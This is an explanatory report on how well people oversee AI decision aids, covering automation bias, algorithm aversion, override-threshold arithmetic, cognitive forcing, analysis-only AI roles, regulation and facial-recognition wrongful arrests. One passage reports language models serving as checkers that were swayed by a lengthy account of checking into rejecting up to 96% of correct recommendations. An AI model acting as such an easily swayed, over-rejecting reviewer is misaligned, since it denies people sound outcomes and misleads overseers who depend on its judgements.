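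### When do the two together beat the better one?

Suppose an organisation has an AI and a person who can each do a task. It could use the AI alone, the person alone, or both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023 that had measured all of these options. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which puts different tasks on one scale:

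g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ typical spread of scores

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Human–AI combinations clearly did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23). A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its product improves staff decisions even when the product would have done better without the staff, at least on the outcome the researchers measured.

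Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the humans were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

One research group tested people on two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

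Nearly all of these experiments gave the human the final decision, as human-review rules do. The results are awkward for those rules because organisations are most likely to buy an AI where it does better than their staff, and staff review tends to lower accuracy in those cases. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

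Schlicker and colleagues found both kinds of loss in one experiment. In the first block, participants with the AI scored 81%, below the AI's own 90%. In later blocks, when the AI was failing, they did better than the AI but fell below their unaided standard. The researchers propose two definitions of successful oversight: the pair does better than the AI, or the pair does no worse than the unaided human. An organisation that wants a reviewer in case the AI breaks down might accept the small loss in ordinary weeks if she reliably caught the breakdown, but participants in this experiment mostly didn't catch it.

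Results also varied widely between the studies in the meta-analysis. The losses were in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), where people choose among fixed options. Results were better in tasks that involved creating open-ended content. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

### Learning from results

People in these experiments may have had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and participants were not told the right answers. Only ten papers included a condition with this feedback.

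Human-AI combinations did somewhat better against the best single performer when people received feedback (*g* = 0.12) than when they didn't (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). One interpretation is that explanations mislead people at first, then help once people have learned from experience when to believe them.

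No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues present the result as a reason to run such experiments. They also note that people learn best from feedback that is accurate and prompt.

Doctors received noisy feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, PLOS Digital Health, July 2026). In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctors chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

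The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. That left about ten more patients untreated in the second group of 30 than in the first. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five fewer patients in the second group would have recovered.

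Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest. They had treated almost everyone in the first group, so they had little chance to see what happened without the drug. Their rating was more accurate for the second group because they had often withheld the drug and could compare the results.

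A second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when both ratings should have been zero.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the labels may have been sensible at first, because the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had no warning that the AI was experimental. The final ratings, which came after 60 results, are harder to defend. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without attributing the labels to an AI, which again suggests that wrong labels mislead people whether or not they think an AI produced them.

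Learning is harder in a benefits office than it was in this experiment, because a caseworker rarely finds out which of her decisions were wrong, and when she does, it may be only months later through an appeal. She would need to see many of her own mistakes before she could tell which kinds of label to distrust.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

Professionals may do no better when the AI's error is unfairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

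A conscientious loan officer could review every application she receives and still miss an AI's bias against women. A recommendation to reject one woman may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares how the system treats hundreds of women and men.

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information to work with. When someone phones the county to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation, using a risk score calculated from government records as an aid. After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

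The workers changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval, which would normally discourage objections.

The most likely reason is that the call workers had their own evidence. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so a score could conflict with something they had just heard or read. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording and a few details about the patient. A strength of the Allegheny result is that it comes from real decisions that had consequences. However, it describes a tendency across many calls, some wrong scores still got through, and nobody designed the fault as an experiment. It is good evidence that experienced staff *can* notice errors when they have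 independent information about the case.

### Why rare errors slip through

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

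People who have searched fifty images and found nothing give up sooner on the next one. They also want stronger evidence before reporting a target, because almost none of the images have contained one. Both habits are understandable, but together they lead people to miss rare targets. Wolfe has raised the same concern about breast screening. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), he says about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer. Even if an AI cleared half the cases, the share among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

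An operator who reviews AI outputs is also searching for something rare, in this case errors. The figures for hidden objects may not carry over exactly to wrong benefit decisions, but the incentives are similar. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers catch 40% of the 500 wrong labels each month, which leaves 300. The office then buys a system that is right 99% of the time and makes only 100 errors a month. If the caseworkers now catch 20% of them, 80 get through. Claimants are much better off, but the improvement came from the software. The caseworkers now catch one error for every 500 claims they review, down from one for every 50.

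Errors were far more common than this in most of the experiments above. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their flawed set, and 20 of the 40 recommendations in the heart-sound study were wrong. Participants therefore had more reason to be suspicious than a caseworker using a system that is 99% accurate. In this respect, the laboratory results probably overstate how well people catch an AI's mistakes in practice.

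### Losing the skill to check

An operator who can catch errors today may be less able to do so after a year of working with the AI, a loss researchers call deskilling. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and no longer writes her own. She may lose her sense of what a contract has left out, which she needs to review one.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

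The study was observational and had no control group, so AI may not have caused all of the change. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Doctors may also have used AI for some kinds of patient and not others, which would make the unaided procedures harder to compare. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming, and concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

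AI also improves colonoscopy while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If both findings hold up, a clinic that adopts AI will find more adenomas on most days than it would have without AI, but fewer on days when the system fails and its doctors work alone.

The doctors Budzyń and colleagues studied had learned to find adenomas before they started using AI. A caseworker who joins the benefits office after it installed its system may never assess a claim from scratch, so she would have no earlier skill to lose.

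## When does a sceptical operator make decisions better?

A caseworker who distrusts the AI will catch more of its mistakes, but she will also overrule it on some claims where it was right. If the AI is usually right, she has far more chances to overrule a correct label than to fix a wrong one.

### Errors fixed and errors added

For a choice between two options, such as "pay" and "refuse", three numbers determine whether review helps:

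- *a*, the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct
- *h*, the share of the AI's errors that the operator overrides
- *f*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the operator overrides

A final decision is right if the AI was right and the operator left its output alone, or if the AI was wrong and the operator overrode it. Adding these together gives the accuracy of the AI and the operator combined:

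joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Without the operator, accuracy would simply be *a*. Review therefore helps only if the errors she fixes, (1 − a)h, outnumber the errors she adds, af. Rearranging gives the condition:

h ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

In the benefits office, *a* is 0.95, so the right-hand side is 19. A caseworker has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong label as a correct one. If the system were right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

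A caseworker who overrides 60% of wrong labels and only 5% of correct ones makes the office's decisions worse, even though she sounds careful. With 9,500 correct labels a month, she overrides 475 of them, which is more than the number of wrong labels she overrides.

| Caseworker | Wrong labels she misses | Correct labels she overrides | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
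| h = 0.60, f = 0.05 | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| h = 0.60, f = 0.02 | 200 | 190 | 390 |

In other words, review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. The caseworker is right in 300 of her 775 overrides (39%) at *f* = 0.05, and in 300 of 490 (61%) at *f* = 0.02. Even someone who caught every error would do net harm in this office if she overrode more than about 5.3% of the correct labels.

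### When one mistake is worse than another

The table counts every wrong decision equally. Suppose instead that an uncorrected AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override. The threshold then falls from 19 to 1.9, and the first caseworker's ratio of 12 is well above it. If a wrong override counts as one unit of harm, the AI's errors add up to 5,000 units without her review, and all the errors together add up to 2,475 with it. Her review reduces total harm once an uncorrected AI error is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong override.

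The harm from a mistake depends on what happens to the claimant, whoever made it. If wrongly refusing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly paying someone, the threshold of 1.9 applies only to "refuse" labels. For "pay" labels the larger harm comes from overriding a correct label, because that denies money to a person entitled to it. If the AI is 95% accurate on both labels, the threshold for overriding "pay" is 190. A caseworker should therefore feel free to overturn refusals but mostly leave payments alone, and an instruction to be equally sceptical of both would be a mistake. The factor of ten is a value judgement, and a finance ministry might choose a different factor from a claimants' charity.

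The formula makes some assumptions that often fail. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the right one, but a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so *h* should count only overrides that reach the right answer. The formula also treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. An office that measures *h* in a test where half the labels are wrong will probably overestimate it. Averages can also hide differences between groups of claims, as overriding might help foster carers and harm everyone else. Finally, the formula ignores the caseworker's time and any value claimants place on having a person hear them.

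### Seeing better or objecting more

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates two things that a single accuracy score mixes together. *Sensitivity* is how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she wants before she objects. The standard measure of sensitivity is

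d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve.

The caseworker who overrides only 2% of correct labels is better at telling correct labels from wrong ones than the first caseworker in the table, with a d′ of about 2.3 compared with about 1.9. If the first caseworker only became more reluctant to object, until she too overrode 2% of correct labels, the standard model predicts that she would catch about 44% of the wrong ones. The office would then make about 471 wrong decisions, hardly fewer than the 500 it would make without her.

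The best she could do by adjusting her criterion is about 422, which would mean overriding only 27% of wrong labels and 0.6% of correct ones. If a missed error were ten times as bad as a wrong override, she would do best to override about 73% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and adjusting it can't make up for poor sensitivity.

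In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people were asked to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer of the wrong figures than the other participants did, and also fewer of the correct ones. The extra typing had moved their criterion for rejecting a figure, but after statistical adjustment their accuracy was no different.

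The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A more suspicious person who doesn't know the rules still can't tell which figures break them. Gaube and colleagues add that a badly designed interface or too little time can keep an overseer from noticing the relevant cues.

A high catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer, human or otherwise, makes good decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models caught nearly all the errors. But when a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully someone had supposedly checked it, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Even if that model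 caught every error, it would be useful only where about half of the recommendations were wrong. People may not react to such accounts in the same way, but the same calculation applies to human reviewers.

### Cardiologists who rejected correct advice

Research on automation bias mostly concerns people who trust machines too much. A large literature also covers algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid relying on an algorithm even when it does better than people. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people lost confidence in an algorithm once they had seen it err. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people may expect too much of an algorithm at first and then doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.

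The same people can show both aversion to algorithms and a preference for them. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites research that found more aversion in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, and other research that found conditions under which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

A trial at a hospital in Arkansas is a clear medical example of too much distrust. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, both with and without an AI, to identify severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the 100 others.

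The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of the severe cases without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have recognised 100% if they had accepted every flag. Most of their errors involved "low-gradient" disease, in which the pressure difference across the valve is lower than doctors expect in a severe case. They kept making these errors even after the AI had given them the right answer. They finished about 24% faster with the AI.

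The condition for useful review applies here too. The AI's flags were right 100 times out of 118, which puts the threshold at 5.6, meaning that the cardiologists had to reject wrong flags at 5.6 times the rate they rejected correct ones to break even. They rejected about 16% of the correct flags, so they would have had to reject about 90% of the wrong ones. Missing a severe case is surely worse than sending someone for an unnecessary test, so they would have had to do better still.

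The cardiologists had some reason to doubt the system, since they had never used it before the trial and had no track record to go on. The AI's perfect score may also overstate its accuracy, as it caught 82.2% of severe cases in an earlier test on American patients. Its maker, Echo IQ, sponsored the trial and employs one of the researchers. The trial shows that experienced doctors can reject good advice, but with only five readers from one department, it can't show how often they do.

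Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a JAMA essay with a much broader conclusion, that doctors may soon worsen the results of an AI that is better than they are. The essay cites algorithm aversion, found in roughly 75% of studies on the topic, as one reason. One of its four authors runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Their argument depends on *a* being higher than the doctor's own accuracy on the cases in question, and they acknowledge that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated exams.

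### Are sceptics better reviewers?

Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those with more negative views missed fewer of the AI's errors but also overrode more of its correct figures. On balance they were more accurate. Beck and colleagues recommend that organisations consider attitudes to AI when choosing reviewers.

An organisation with a good AI should hesitate before it hires sceptics on this evidence. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which makes *a* about 0.43 and the threshold only 0.75. A participant who rejected figures at random would therefore have improved on the AI, and almost any extra suspicion improves decisions under those conditions. In the benefits office, where the threshold is 19, the same sceptics might do more harm than good.

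An organisation wants a way to raise *h* without raising *f*. None of the experiments described below cleanly demonstrates one, partly because several measured only what happened when the AI was wrong.

### Warnings, training and practice

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes does little to stop them from following its wrong instructions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes students who monitored a simplified flight simulator with an automated aid that told them when to act. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

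These students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They had enough doubt to justify checking the gauges, but they often failed to check them.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared three sets of instructions. Students told they *could* check the aid followed 3.84 of its six wrong instructions on average. Those told they *must* check it followed 3.31, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. A third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it, and followed only 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages made no difference. None of the instructions helped students notice events the aid had failed to mention.

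The training probably raised *h* without changing *f* much, because anyone who looked at the gauges could see whether the aid was right. This is an inference, since Skitka's analysis of this experiment covers only the aid's failures. It would also apply only where the operator can check the aid against something like a gauge. Training didn't protect the Pakistani doctors in the previous section from planted errors.

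In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the AI's first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all correct for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Participants who hadn't noticed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious, so practice with a failing system may need to include the right answers. This would fit the tentative hint in Berger and colleagues' review that feedback helps. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment also had no consistent effect.

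### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing tries to change what operators do, whatever they believe about the AI. In the influential experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some of the 199 participants included in the analysis saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

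When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design. The forcing design group followed the AI's error in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for the other group. The improvement is large, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

Across all the questions, however, accuracy barely moved, from 56% to 57%. Since people did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Estimated from the rounded averages, the share of the AI's correct suggestions that they failed to use rose from about 28% without forcing to about 33% with it. So forcing seems to have raised both *h* and *f*. Because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the benefits office, the same shift in *h* and *f* would fix about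 95 more wrong labels a month and spoil about 475 more correct ones.

A different version of the experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and this did no better than the explanation alone.

Later results on having operators judge a case before seeing the AI's advice are mixed. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment gained nothing from it overall. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Deferring less can mean rejecting more good advice along with the bad, so it doesn't always improve decisions. The results may be mixed because an independent judgement helps only if the operator is good at the task and confident enough to keep her answer.

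People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can reduce performance. A caseworker with 19 minutes per claim might tolerate being made to give a first judgement on a few doubtful claims, but probably not on all 500.

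### Holding the operator to account

Psychologists have long suspected that people check more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. In a thesis on accountability in work with automation, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

Professional pilots were less responsive to imposed accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights with automation failures and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. A later analysis of the data found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better. An employer can't conclude much from that, because careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable in the first place. Imposed accountability may also add little for professionals who already know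 that mistakes can kill people.

Accountability can also make an operator override the AI more or less often, depending on what she has to answer for, without helping her see which labels are wrong. A caseworker who must defend every wrong refusal has a reason to override more "refuse" labels, including correct ones. Having to justify every override would discourage her from overriding, as Sterz and colleagues suspected, much like the extra typing in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

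### Pointing to the doubtful cases

A general warning applies equally to every output, so it can only raise or lower an operator's overall suspicion. A warning about a particular case could help her tell correct outputs from wrong ones, if the warning is accurate.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their Pakistani trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. As a general cue, the treatment group was told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light, based on the average rating from three other language models. The control group saw only the recommendations.

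Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most promising result among these remedies, but the score combines all six cases, so it doesn't separate *h* from *f*. The trial also doesn't show which of the two cues raised the score. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. The lights could also mislead a physician, who would see green next to a wrong diagnosis if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

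Still, a decent light could help a lot, because the threshold would differ greatly between the labels it marks and the rest. Suppose it marks 1,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 labels as doubtful, including 300 of the 500 wrong ones. The AI is right about only 70% of the marked labels, so the threshold for them falls to 2.3, while it rises to 44 for the other 9,000.

The caseworker with *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.05, who increased errors when she reviewed everything, reduces them if she reviews only the doubtful group. She fixes 180 errors there and adds 35, which lowers the office's total from 500 to 355. But 200 of the remaining errors are labels that the light marked as sound, and no caseworker will have looked at them.

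## What changes when AI is confined to analysis?

Confining the AI to analysis removes its answer from the screen, whereas warnings, training, cognitive forcing and warning lights all leave it there. A caseworker at the benefits office would open a claim and find no "pay" or "refuse" label to accept or override. The test would then be how often she reaches the right decision with the material the AI has gathered for her.

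### What the role allows and forbids

An AI in an analysis role may retrieve evidence, take measurements, point out conflicts and state how uncertain it is about any of these. It may not give a verdict, rank people or options, or recommend an action. For one claim, the difference might look like this:

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| "March payslip, page 6: €2,140" | "Income too high: refuse" |
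| "Irregular deposits since January: €900" | "Fraud risk: 78 out of 100" |
| "Rent is €650 on page 14 and €700 on page 31" | "Ignore page 31" |
| "Page 9 is hard to read: €350 or €850" | "Probably eligible (71%)" |
| "No tenancy agreement in the file" | "Suspend the claim" |

The caseworker can check everything in the left-hand column by opening the file, but that material can still steer her. If the AI lists three irregular deposits and leaves out the letter that explains them, it comes close to recommending a refusal. Order matters too. Sorting one claimant's documents by date is harmless, but sorting claimants by the number of conflicts in their files ranks them. The office could limit this problem by deciding in advance what the AI must report for every claim, such as all income, all rents and all missing documents.

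### Telling a pilot what is wrong, or what to do

Sarter and Schroeder tested this distinction in aviation in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches on which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed how to respond. The displays were sometimes wrong.

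Accurate information on either the status or the command display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A likely reason status displays did less harm is that a pilot who reads a description still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as described. The groups were small, however. Wrong descriptions also did harm, so confining an unreliable AI to analysis doesn't make it safe.

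Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*. Their 18 participants had to decide which units should engage which targets. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it suggested decisions than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy in both cases. Confining the aid to analysis was therefore an advantage when the aid was more reliable, and organisations are more likely to buy the more reliable aid.

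Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. With more automation, people had better routine performance and less workload, but did worse when the automation failed. These losses seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

The main reason for doubt is that most of this work used simplified laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear-plant operators in a realistic simulator and didn't find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Experienced crews with many other instruments may depend less on what any one aid displays.

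### Evidence for and against

A more recent proposal is for the AI to supply evidence for and against a hypothesis that the operator picks. Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He contrasts it with the "recommend and defend" pattern of most explainable AI, in which the system gives an answer and then justifies it. An evaluative system may also suggest hypotheses or filter out unlikely ones, but the operator decides which ones to explore. A caseworker could ask what in the file points to undeclared work, then what points away from it.

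Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, this compares how often a piece of evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of evidence = log(share with the evidence if true ÷ share with the evidence if false)

A positive number supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of claimants with undeclared work have irregular deposits in their files, as do 30% of other claimants. The ratio is 2, so the deposits count as evidence of undeclared work. But if only 5 in every 100 claimants have undeclared work, about 3 of those 5 will have irregular deposits, and so will 28 or 29 of the other 95. Fewer than one in ten claimants with such deposits would have undeclared work. A caseworker who sees "evidence for" and forgets how rare undeclared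 work is could still refuse the wrong people.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against than when given recommendations or explanations alone. Those given the evidence relied on the AI less, and were slightly more likely than people given recommendations to disregard it when they should have used it.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which decisions did not improve and everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Participants' comments indicated that many had engaged only superficially with the evidence. The researchers still consider the framework promising and want it tested in specific professions with higher stakes. Two experiments with opposite results can't establish whether the method works, but they show that people don't automatically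 weigh the evidence a system gives them.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Evaluative AI can also take more time, which costs money. If reading the evidence adds three minutes to each claim, a caseworker with 500 claims a month needs another 25 hours a month. Unless her office hires more staff or reduces the caseload, she will be under pressure to skim the evidence.

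### Where regulators draw the line

A 2016 US law excludes clinical software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions isn't banned, but the FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence before it goes on sale.

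This test permits recommendations, and in January 2026 the FDA became more lenient about them. As the law firm Hooper Lundy explains, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. If confined to analysis, that software could display the three kinds of information but not name the drug.

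The FDA is stricter about software used for urgent decisions. It would tolerate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but would regulate the same software as a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider anything else. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

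The condition about independent review is close to the idea of a checkable output, but the guidance allows something weaker. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the algorithm, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data. Of these, only the facts about the patient could help a doctor spot a mistake in a particular case.

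The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that AI is high-risk in listed areas such as benefits, credit and hiring. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of four kinds of work: performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, detecting departures from past decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment. Searching, indexing and translating files are typical preparatory tasks. A tool that lists a claimant's missing documents would probably qualify for the exemption.

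A system that profiles people in these areas stays high-risk whatever its task, so a personal default score is very unlikely to be exempt as a preparatory task. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The provider makes the initial assessment of whether its system is exempt and has to document it, although it has a commercial interest in the answer.

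The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning splits its lowest level of AI in two. Level 1A supports people in gathering and analysing information, while level 1B also helps them choose a decision or action. The analysis role corresponds almost exactly to level 1A. Both levels count as "assistance", so a buyer told only that a tool is level 1 doesn't know whether it also helps with decisions.

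US states have focused on denials of medical care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care for reasons of medical necessity. A Texas law of the same year forbids using automated systems to make such denials "wholly or partly". California's law still lets software inform the professional's decision. It requires the professional to consider the patient's own circumstances, but a signature doesn't prove that they did.

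### How a lead became an arrest

Facial-recognition software compares a picture with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. Many US police departments call the result an investigative lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone further. In principle this is close to an analysis role, although the software already ranks the candidates.

In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. An analyst with the Michigan State Police searched for the thief's face using a still from the security video and picked out an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The report sent to Detroit's police carried a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she chose Williams.

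Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000.

The software and the contractor both picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so the detective had one piece of evidence rather than two. Suppose a database contains ten million people and one in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a witness. That makes 100 lookalikes, and the software is very good at finding them. If the thief isn't in the database, the search will still return an innocent person who is unusually likely to be picked from a line-up. A phone record that placed Williams somewhere else would have been independent evidence.

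Porcha Woodruff's case went wrong in a similar way. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, after a facial-recognition search and a line-up in which the victim picked her photo. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped that case too.

In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people after facial-recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. There is no good count of how many matches were right, so the cases don't give an error rate. They do show that officers often skipped the further investigation that a lead is supposed to start.

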